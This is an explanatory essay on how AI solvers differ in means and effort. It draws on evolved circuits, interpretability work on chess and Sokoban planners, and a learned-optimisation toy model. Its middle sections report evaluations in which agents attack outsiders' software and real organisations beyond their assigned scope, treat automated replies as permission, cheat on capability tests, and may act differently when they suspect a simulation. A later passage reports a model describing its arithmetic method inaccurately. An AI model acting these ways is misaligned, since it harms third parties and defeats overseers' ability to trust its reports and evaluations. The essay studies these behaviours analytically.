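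A better test, such as a longer measurement, might have excluded the radio. But it could still have passed the successful oscillators that depended on their surroundings, because they did produce the required output. These stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as part of their wiring and failed without it.

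Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation couldn't have produced a new sensor like this, because its programmer decides beforehand which influences can reach the circuit. A simulated search for an oscillator is like logical chess in this respect. Moving the search onto a physical board made the domain richer, even though the algorithm had no information about computers or radios.

The effects, however, were tiny: the unstable signals measured between 10 and 50 millivolts, and the circuits amplified radio waves that were already there. Nothing in such a circuit could look for a stronger signal or stop anyone from switching off the computers. Arbital's list of options in real chess includes the program using its circuits as a radio to get onto the internet and build a more intelligent successor. The experiment makes the unexpected radio more believable, but using it to get online and build a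 successor would take a system that can plan.

### The same assignment given to different AI agents

Current AI agents can plan, at least to some extent, and their interfaces often reach much further than a circuit board. An *agent* here is a language model that can issue commands to a computer and see the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests these agents with security exercises. In a typical exercise, the agent must find a hidden piece of text on a practice network, and the instructions list which parts of the network are in scope.

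Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) report such tests on OpenAI models in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. The exercises were hard, and each agent usually began with a summary of its failed earlier attempts. The agent also appeared to have internet access, although the internet wasn't listed as in scope. All of this was simulated, with other language models supplying the results of the agent's commands.

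The researchers measured how often an agent tried to put malicious code into outsiders' software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. These figures cover only the most serious stage. The rate for all out-of-scope actions was higher, because some runs left the permitted scope in other ways and ended before reaching that stage.

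A language model wrote the scenarios from instructions describing situations likely to bring out this behaviour, so 29.2% doesn't estimate how often Astra does this in ordinary work. The researchers also picked out the 10 of 100 scenarios in which Astra had gone out of scope most often in early testing. In 50 later runs on those ten, it reached the most serious stage 26 times. If the overall figure covers all 100 scenarios with five runs each, excluding these ten would lower it only to about 27%. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is weaker because that model faced a smaller set of scenarios.

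The difference between models may partly reflect ability. Some runs used up their budget while the agent was stuck at an earlier stage, and an agent that tried and got stuck counts the same as one that never tried. Souly and colleagues think it matters more that an agent may behave differently if it notices signs of a simulation. Astra mentioned such signs more often than the older models and sometimes gave them as a reason for going ahead, but it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. The researchers can't say how much of the increase across models comes from agents noticing these signs.

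Two months earlier, similar behaviour had occurred on the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an exercise in which seven models made 122 attempts at a security challenge, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 attempts, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35. The other five models took none in their 44 attempts. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a human reviewer refused the malicious code.

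The nine attempts by Mythos 5 are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents used material that an earlier one had left behind. Some instructions were also faulty and led the agent to believe the exercise had no solution within the rules. If Mythos 5 received more of these faulty instructions than other models did, they could explain part of the gap between models. But AISI says that agents sometimes left the scope even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

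### Open connections and missing safeguards

AISI had turned off the cyber classifiers, which are filters the models' developers built to block dangerous activity, in both sets of tests. Willison, a software developer who discussed the July incident on his blog, finds it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets.

He is right that the set-up matters. A filter that blocks a command before it takes effect is part of the connection between the solver and the world, so turning it off widens the action interface. Commercial users normally get the narrower interface. AISI wanted to know what the models could do at their most capable, and we can't infer from the results how often a customer's agent would do the same thing with its filters on.

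The open connection made actions against outsiders possible, but it doesn't explain why the models behaved differently. All seven had internet access in the July exercise, and most never used it against outsiders. Something about the model, perhaps its abilities or its training, also affected whether it did.

Souly and colleagues also took the ten scenarios where Astra most often left the scope and added a sentence to the task description saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The model and its apparent internet connection stayed the same. Astra's rate of the most serious behaviour fell from 52% (26 of 50 runs) to about 8% (4 of 49). The clearer description prevented most of the attacks, but with only 49 runs, the true remaining rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

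Before the change, Astra often discussed the scope in its written reasoning and sometimes went ahead even after deciding that a target was outside it. In 82% of runs on these scenarios, it asked for permission to take a specific action. The only reply it could get was an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A person might have said no, so the absence of one is another relevant feature of the set-up. But a person wouldn't have helped in the runs where Astra attacked without asking.

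In another group of incidents, the task description was wrong about the interface. Anthropic reports that, in security exercises set up by an outside partner, the instructions for its Claude models described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Actions that would have been harmless in the simulation therefore had real consequences. Anthropic counts four such incidents, and according to Help Net Security, the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

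### Whether an unlisted route counts as success

Shortcuts of this sort also affect measurements of what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task disallows.

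The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative, and the highest figure is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

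All three estimates come from the same attempts and differ only in how forbidden routes are counted. Similarly, a player who wins by moving the opponent's king has one win if we count only the final position, but none if we also consider how the player reached it. Removing the list of permitted actions from a success criterion changes the task, and GPT-5.6 Sol performs much better on the changed task. METR also thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the high rate isn't purely a property of the model.

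### When the ranking of models reverses

noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that METR's August 2026 investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found that agents facing an impossible task had looked for a way out and ended up collaborating. OpenAI then built a test of whether models exceed their assigned scope when given a difficult or impossible task. According to noze, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in about half of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

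That is the opposite of AISI's ranking, in which Astra did worse. OpenAI also reports in its documentation for Astra that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope.

The two sets of results could both be accurate. OpenAI changed Astra's training partly to improve this kind of behaviour, and the improvement may carry over to some situations better than others. Astra may also recognise some tests as tests, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges. AISI's scenarios were also unusual because they included a history of failures and an internet connection that the agent could easily take for an oversight. Whatever the explanation, the claim that Astra stays in scope more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol is incomplete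 unless it specifies the set-up.

GPT-5.6 Sol's record varies just as much. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate for this model.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Behaviour counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber evaluations | Any attempt at an out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% |
| AISI's July exercise on the live internet | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 1 of 35 attempts |
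| AISI's simulated exercises | Trying to put malicious code into outsiders' software | 6.3% |
| OpenAI's difficult or impossible tasks | Going beyond the assigned scope | About half |

The tests count different things, so their rates don't measure the effect of any single change in the set-up. The rates still make it implausible that the model has a fixed tendency to leave its scope that shows up equally everywhere.

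### Unplanned means with the internet off

A newer result separates means from effects more clearly. In December 2026, AISI reported on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The agent's task was to gain administrative control of part of the network, so doing this was within scope. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

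The designers had mistakenly given the models more access to internal systems than they intended, so the real set-up offered more options than they realized. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the models' safeguards were off and that no human security team was defending the network. These conditions limit what we can conclude from the result about attacks on real companies, but they don't change the contrast between the models that found a way through and the older one that didn't.

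AISI ran the exercise with the internet off. The newer models used methods nobody had planned for, but the effects stayed inside the simulation, much as the evolved radio's effects stayed on the workbench. In the July exercise, by contrast, agents with an open internet connection reached real people. A more capable model is more likely to find an unexpected route, but it will not necessarily affect the outside world by doing so.

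Like the planner in the office, a system gains the wider set of options only when it can think of them and has a channel for acting on them. The tests of AI agents fit this pattern, since models with the same open connection behaved differently, and a single model behaved differently when its instructions changed. We can therefore predict little about which options an agent will use if we know only that its assignment is "retrieve this piece of text."

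## How differently can the same task be solved?

Suppose a chess solver receives a description of the board and can return only a legal move, which removes most of the extra options of real-world chess. Solvers with this interface can still differ in what they store, what they compute during play and what they can represent. They range from simple lookup tables to networks that seem to look several moves ahead.

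### Tables, rules of thumb and search trees

An *endgame table* stores the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. King and rook against king allows at most 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 placements of the three pieces, or about half a million entries counting whose turn it is. A program fills in the table backwards. It marks the positions that are checkmate, then those where the stronger side can move into a marked position, then those where every move open to the weaker side leads to a marked position. It repeats the last two steps until it finds no new positions to mark.

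The solver looks up its position in the table and copies out the move. It can represent only the table's entries. Each additional piece makes the table about sixty times larger, so nobody could extend it to the full game. The table contains the results of an exhaustive search that finished before the game began. Someone who examined only the playing program would find no search in it, even though it plays as well as a perfect searcher.

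A beginner's book covers the same endgame in a few sentences. The player uses the rook to fence the enemy king into a shrinking part of the board, brings their own king up to help, and moves the rook away if the enemy king attacks it. A program can store these rules of thumb in a few lines, and during play it just checks which one applies. It can represent only the features the rules mention, such as whether the rook is under attack. This lets it handle positions that nobody listed, but it makes mistakes when a feature the rules leave out matters. For example, a program with the rule "capture any undefended queen" will take the queen even if this lets the opponent give checkmate on the next turn.

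*Game-tree search* avoids that trap by trying the capture on an internal board and then trying the opponent's replies. It stores the rules of chess and an evaluation function $e$, which estimates how good a position is for the player about to move. If $s_a$ is the position that results from playing move $a$ in position $s$, the value of $s$ at search depth $d$ is

$$V_d(s) = \max_a \bigl[-V_{d-1}(s_a)\bigr], \qquad V_0(s) = e(s).$$

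The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking four turns ahead (two for each player) means considering around 810,000 positions, and looking six ahead means 729 million. Real engines save work by skipping branches that can't affect the result or don't look promising. Stockfish, one of the strongest, combines its search with a small neural network that evaluates positions quickly. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) has a larger network that rates moves and predicts results, and its search concentrates on the branches the network rates highly.

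Such an engine can represent far more positions than an endgame table, but its search tree still contains only chess positions. Nothing in it represents the opponent's tiredness or the computer's electricity supply. The engine usually plays better if it searches for longer, but it never chooses a move to gain more search time, so it is bounded in effort in the sense defined earlier.

### Playing without a search tree

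A network can also learn to imitate the results of a search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, called *action values*, and would have taken about 8,864 days without parallel computation. They then trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict these values. The largest had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

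For each legal move, the network spreads its prediction over 128 bands of winning percentage, and the policy plays the move with the highest average winning percentage. The largest network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, with no explicit search during play. So at least one solver can play at that level without building a tree of moves and replies, but the experiment doesn't show how often training would produce such a solver if nobody supplied the labels.

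The network solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, which required getting every move of the solution right. Only 1.33% of the starting positions also appeared in the training data, so memorised positions can't explain the result. The network must have learned something that carries over to new positions.

The phrase "no explicit search" needs qualification. The policy runs the network once for each legal move and compares the predictions, which is a search one move deep. It also sometimes used Stockfish. The labels gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, so several winning moves could look equally good, and the network had no memory of its earlier plan. As a result, it sometimes switched between plans and failed to win. To prevent this, when the five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the policy played the one Stockfish ranked highest. The rating therefore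 reflects the network plus a little search by Stockfish in positions that were already almost won.

The maximising broom does the opposite of this wandering. It keeps working because it can always make success a little more certain, while the network may not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. The broom's only measure of success is filling the cauldron, and the network's is winning. The network wanders instead of finishing because the people who prepared its labels rounded off the top of the scale, a detail that the instruction "win this chess game" would never include.

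The network's inputs also limit what it can represent. They include the current board and a few counters but not the earlier moves, so the network can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a separate check for this.

They also compared their network with other engines, including AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. The tournament ratings below come from games between the programs, so they aren't comparable with the 2895 rating against people.

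| Solver | Tree search during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's move-suggesting network | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's move-suggesting network | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

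Search clearly helps when the network stays the same. Leela with search is rated 566 rating points above its own move-suggesting network, so under the standard rating formula it should take about 96% of the points in a match between them. But the 270-million-parameter network and AlphaZero with search have almost identical puzzle scores, though only AlphaZero builds a tree. Nobody could tell which kind of program it was from a score of about 95% on these puzzles alone.

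We can easily check a program's code for a search tree, but it is harder to know whether a network has learned to do something similar in its layers. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers but kept the number of parameters fixed, networks with eight or more layers solved about 80% of a smaller puzzle set, while those with two and four solved 55% and 41%. Extra layers would help a network that worked through a line of play step by step, but they also help with many other kinds of calculation.

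### Evidence of look-ahead inside a network

Leela's move-suggesting network provides better evidence, because researchers have altered its internal calculations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, without the tree search it is normally used with. This network has a separate list of numbers, or *activations*, for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can change the activations for one square and leave the rest alone.

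The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, removed those that a weaker network could solve, and kept only those that Leela solved, which left about 22,500. Simple rules are unlikely to be enough in these positions, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the "third move" is the one Leela would make after its opponent's reply.

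In one experiment, which used *activation patching*, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that changed the best move but barely affected a weaker network's output. They ran Leela on both boards, copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run, and let the calculation continue. If this made Leela much less likely to choose the right move, then Leela had been using the information in that square's activations.

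The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares reduced them by only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%. This comparison excludes the square the researchers had altered and the one where the first move lands, which matter for obvious reasons.

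The researchers also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. Transformers move information between positions through components called *attention heads*. One head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Zeroing the one number that controls this connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Removing all 4,095 of the head's other connections at once had a much smaller effect.

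Other heads follow how particular pieces move. If the third move would put a rook on a new square, blocking the "rook heads" from using that square should remove information about what the rook could do from there. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking heads for other pieces made little difference.

Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that extracts information from a network's activations. It predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so the probe wasn't working out the answer by itself. The accuracy was high partly because the puzzles had a single best line and Leela had solved them all. A probe can also find information that a network never uses, so the interventions are stronger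 evidence that Leela's choice depends on future moves.

These experiments followed one line of play at a time and didn't test whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked at 609 puzzles where Leela was roughly evenly split between two good first moves. Interfering with the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. So the network seems to compare alternatives by what happens later, as a search would.

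Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh was much harder for a probe to read. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, and much less in other patterns. In 83% of the puzzles they selected, the reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before selection. Their clearest mechanism may therefore be partly specialised for sacrifices. Cruz doesn't claim to have settled whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

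### When look-ahead doesn't decide the move

A network can also look ahead successfully and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have chosen if its calculation had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output was different. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead still worked.

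Most of the rejected solutions were sacrifices, and Leela usually played quieter moves instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favoured safe play, so they altered the activations to weaken this bias and recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Leela's own estimate of the result was also higher for the position after the correct move in 97% of cases, so one part of the network could rate the better position higher while another part chose a worse move.

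A newer Leela network shows a similar failure in a very simple case. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position where White can give checkmate at once. The network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. A search that tried every legal move and recognised checkmate could not make this mistake. Lin and colleagues traced separate, largely parallel pathways for the candidate moves, and attributed the mating move's low probability to the network giving too much weight to a defensive weakness. This explanation comes from one position, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

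These failures limit what we can infer from finding a search-like mechanism in a network. If heuristics in later layers can override it, the mechanism alone doesn't determine what the solver will do. A safety argument that relied on "the network searches only over legal moves" would also have to cover anything else that affects the output. In Leela's case, the interface covers this by discarding illegal moves at the end.

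### Planning in a box-pushing game

Leela's training targets came from tree searches by an earlier version of the engine, so its look-ahead might imitate those searches. The puzzle game Sokoban allows a test without such training targets. A player moves around an 8 × 8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

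In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban from rewards. The agent is *model-free*, meaning that its designers gave it no explicit component for predicting the effects of its actions. It is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, and performs three rounds of internal computation before each action. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

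Some probes trained on the agent's activations predicted whether the agent would later step onto each square, and from which direction. Others predicted whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe's output was up, down, left, right or never. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the agent had already computed much of this information.

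Together, the predictions formed arrows that usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers could follow the agent's planning by watching the arrows change. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and often several grew at once. In some examples, the agent started with an obvious route, found it blocked and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows more accurately predicted what it would later do.

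This resembles *parallel bidirectional search*, which explores from the start and the goal at once and extends several routes together. The evidence for this algorithm comes from looking at examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the agent has plans at all. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) investigates the mechanism more directly in a network of the same type. It identifies channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board, that represent how inclined the agent is to move in a given direction, immediately and later on.

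Bush and colleagues then tested whether the plans affect behaviour. They built levels with a long route and a short one that the agent would normally take. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction pattern to a square where the long route began. In one set of levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other they were for a box it pushed. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

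| Layer altered | Agent's path: learned pattern | Agent's path: random pattern | Box's path: learned pattern | Box's path: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns had similar strength, so the difference isn't just the result of disturbing the network. Changing the plan usually changed the agent's behaviour in the intended way, although redirecting boxes was less reliable, especially in the first layer. The probes became accurate around the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

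The agent formed plans in some new situations, including levels with extra boxes and targets and levels where walls appeared or disappeared during play. Nothing suggests that its planning reaches beyond the grid. There are $5^{64}$, or about $5 \times 10^{44}$, ways to assign one of five push labels to every square, though most of them don't correspond to a possible plan. This set is enormous but can be described in one sentence, so a solver can search a huge number of options and still be bounded in means.

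Effort is harder to classify here than in a chess engine, because the agent can stand still to get more computation before its next useful move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes evidence that the network seeks extra computation when it needs it. Its effort isn't necessarily open-ended, since it may stop waiting once it has a workable plan, but the possibility of waiting shows that a solver can have some control over its effort even in a small grid world.

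### Stored answers in a general language model

A more general system doesn't necessarily use a more general method for each task. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that can write essays and discuss medical symptoms, adds two-digit numbers partly by looking up stored results. Given 36 + 59, it runs two calculations in parallel. One uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits and retrieves the stored result that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together these give 95.

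The lookup needs far fewer entries than a complete table, because there are only 100 pairs of last digits, compared with 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Interventions support this account. Suppressing the features that represent the final 6 makes the model confidently answer 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The match isn't perfect, because suppressing the final 9 gives 91 rather than the 92 that the same reasoning predicts.

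When somebody asks the model how it got the answer, its reply describes the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens, instead of the method it used. Its explanation therefore reveals no more about its method than its correct answer does.

The model also uses its stored fact about 6 and 9 outside arithmetic exercises, such as when it predicts the end time in a table of astronomical observations or works out the year of a journal volume from the volume number and the year the journal began. In a longer expression such as (4 + 5) × 3, similar lookups supply an intermediate result that the model doesn't output directly. These facts feed into whatever the rest of the model is doing, whereas a row in a lookup table can only lead to its stored output. Finding a lookup in a general system therefore doesn't establish the limits that would hold if the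 whole solver were a table.

### Search within a task and goals in the world

Different systems can carry out the instruction "get me the cheapest flight" in different ways. One program might search a list of air fares and return the cheapest, with no influence on the fares. Another might search for ways to change the fares, such as writing to the airline, or reserving and canceling seats in the hope of triggering a discount. Both programs search, so internal search alone doesn't turn a harmless tool into an open-ended agent, although people sometimes treat it as the feature that does.

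We can describe their common structure as

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} U\bigl(M(a)\bigr),$$

where $A$ is the set of options considered, $M$ predicts the consequences of each option, and $U$ scores those consequences. For the program that sorts fares, $A$ contains the rows of the list and $M$ merely reads the price. For a chess engine, $A$ contains sequences of legal moves and $M$ applies the rules of chess. For the planner in the office, $A$ includes emails and $M$ predicts what people will do when they read them. All three pick the option with the highest score, so the presence of a maximising search doesn't distinguish them.

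Restricting the interface limits $A$ but may leave $M$ very broad, so a player limited to legal moves can still choose them to unsettle an opponent. Leela's network can't adapt to a particular opponent's mood, because its input describes only the chess position. A language model's input can describe almost anything, and its training text includes a lot about how people react. Even if both systems return only legal moves, the language model's choice may depend on consequences that Leela doesn't represent.

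A reader can find $A$, $M$ and $U$ in the code of a hand-written program. For a learned solver, researchers have to infer them, and their methods influence what they find. Bush and colleagues looked for movements on squares, using probes that could only assign each square one of five labels. Their experiments are good evidence that the Sokoban agent plans over the grid, but they couldn't have detected a kind of plan that nobody thought to look for. Such a plan is unlikely here because the agent's input is restricted. The same probes would provide much less reassurance about a network with broader input, such as the researchers' email.

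Chess engines have surpassed people for decades, and making their searches stronger hasn't given them options away from the board. They are a counterexample to the broadest version of a worry some people have, that a search process powerful enough to solve hard problems will also start pursuing goals in the world. But chess doesn't rule out the narrower worry about general systems. When a model is trained to get good results over a whole conversation, its messages influence what the other person says next, so its reward depends partly on its effects on that person. Depending on the training, the model could develop an internal search that chooses messages for those effects, even if it can only produce text.

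## What determines which kind of solver training produces?

A chess engine and a language model can both return legal moves, so the task of playing chess doesn't determine which kind of solver results. The task rules out some solvers, and which of the remaining ones results depends on the training.

### What a task rules out

A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares, each empty or marked X or O, so there are at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ boards. A table with a move for each board fits on any computer, and a few simple rules are also enough to play perfectly. Chess has far too many positions for a table, so a solver that plays the whole game well has to search or learn patterns that carry over to new positions.

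Some tasks may be *AI-complete*, meaning that doing them well would take roughly the full range of human abilities. Solving one would therefore amount to solving artificial intelligence as a whole. Answering every letter sent to a large company might qualify, because the letters could involve law, arithmetic, bereavement or boiler repairs. People usually have to guess whether a task is AI-complete, and they have sometimes guessed wrongly. Narrow search turned out to be enough for good chess, which some early researchers had expected to need something close to general intelligence.

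A task sets a minimum on how capable its solver must be, but no maximum. A general language model, for example, can play tic-tac-toe. A simple task therefore doesn't guarantee a bounded solver, which is a problem because the worry is about solvers that can do too much.

In the office example, the table and the planner scored the same, so which one training produces must depend on other features of the training, such as the number and variety of examples, which solutions the training procedure finds easily, and when it stops.

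### Effort during training and effort during use

A delivery company with ten addresses can work out the best route to each in advance and print the routes for its drivers, but a company with a hundred thousand would do better to teach its drivers to read a map. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) apply similar reasoning to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They ask when training will produce a *learned optimiser* (they say "mesa-optimizer"), a trained model that itself searches among options for those that score well on an internal objective.

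They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training can do this work beforehand by tuning the policy, or it can produce a system that does some of the work itself whenever it meets a new situation. Their model of this trade-off has four quantities:

- $N$ is the number of different situations, or *instances*, in the training environment. Each needs a completely different policy.
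- $P$ is the total optimisation that training applies, in bits. It should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the optimisation that the trained system performs for itself in each instance.
- $f(x)$ is the optimisation that training must spend to produce a system capable of $x$.

After training has spent $f(x)$ on the system's ability to search, it has $P - f(x)$ left for tuning. No two instances share a policy, so it must divide this among all $N$ of them. The system's own search isn't divided, because it only ever works on the instance it is facing. Each instance therefore gets a total of

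$$T(x) = \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad \text{with } f(x) \le P.$$

The model assumes that training reaches the $x$ that maximizes this total. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x^*) = N$. Extra search is worth building until one more bit of it takes $N$ bits of training, since that bit contributes as much as one bit of tuning in every instance.

Suppose, for illustration, that $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 10{,}000$. Then $x^* = N/2$, up to a ceiling of 100, where search uses the whole training budget.

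| Instances $N$ | Best amount of search $x^*$ | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search improves the total by 0.25% with ten instances, so a training procedure that failed to produce search would lose almost nothing. Search doubles the total with 200 instances and multiplies it by ten with 1,000.

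The amount of training matters as well as the variety. If $P$ rises to 1,000,000 while $N$ stays at 200, the best $x$ is still 100, but each instance gets 4,950 bits of tuning, and search provides only about 2% of the total. A long training run on a fixed set of situations therefore favours tuned responses. In practice, developers often add more varied data when they train longer, so $N$ and $P$ tend to grow together.

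### How far to trust the model

The smooth rise in the table comes from the choice of $f$. If a half-built search is useless instead, so that any search takes a fixed 2,500 bits on top of the $x^2$, then search beats pure tuning only when $N$ is above 100, and training on a narrower task would produce no search. This version may be more realistic, because most training methods change a system in small steps that each improve its performance slightly. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such a method may never reach a search algorithm that only helps once most of it is in place. The assumption that training finds the best $x$ is therefore strong.

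The assumption that each instance has its own policy is also doubtful. "Don't leave your queen undefended" helps in millions of chess positions, so a system can learn it once instead of dividing its training among them. The effective $N$ for chess is therefore much smaller than the number of positions. Hubinger and colleagues concede that $N$ is somewhat vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels.

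They also assume that $f(x)$ barely depends on $N$, reasoning that optimisation looks much the same in any environment. But good search methods often exploit the structure of a particular problem. For instance, finding the longest route through a network is easy if the network has no loops, but very hard in general. If a search that works across more kinds of problem is harder to build, then variety favours search less strongly than the formula implies.

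It isn't clear how to count the halvings in an ordinary training run either, so the model is better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model. They offered theoretical considerations instead of experiments because they expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Later evidence of learned planning in chess and Sokoban shows that training can produce something like search, but it doesn't test the formula. Each network was trained on only one game, so the evidence can't show how the amount of search changes with variety.

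### The single maze

Training might also produce a learned optimiser when the training tasks vary little, because an optimiser can be a short way to write down a complicated policy. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system that receives a maze and must output a path through it, but sees only one maze during training. It could store the turns for that maze or learn a general method for finding paths. If the maze is long enough, the general method has the shorter description, so a training procedure that favours short descriptions might produce a solver for all mazes.

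If the correct path through a maze contains 10,000 choices between left and right, storing them takes 10,000 bits. A simple path-finding program might be 200 characters long, or about 1,600 bits. The program is shorter than the stored path for any maze with more than 1,600 such choices, as long as the choices follow no simpler pattern.

The toy model gives almost the opposite answer. With $N = 1$ and $f(x) = x^2$, the best amount of search is only half a bit, because all the training effort can go into that one maze. The answers differ because the toy model measures the effort of finding a good policy, while the compression argument measures the length of the policy found. Training that selected for the shortest program would favour the path-finder, but training that made small improvements to a large network, with plenty of room for 10,000 turns, might well store the turns. A narrow training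 set therefore doesn't guarantee a narrow solver, though it may make one more likely.

A penalty on computing time instead favours the stored list, which answers immediately, over the path-finder, which has to explore. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect time penalties to favour answers and heuristics worked out during training, and penalties on description length to favour search. But a penalty on description length doesn't favour search if the data have no pattern to compress, as when a classifier is trained on random labels.

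The design of the system also matters. A tabular model only fills in a lookup table, so it will never be an optimiser, however many mazes it is trained on. Search is more likely to develop in a recurrent network because it can store intermediate results and use them later. Designers can reduce the benefit of learned search by building in a search algorithm, as they do in chess engines. They can also restrict the tasks in training, perhaps by using many separate services instead of one general system.

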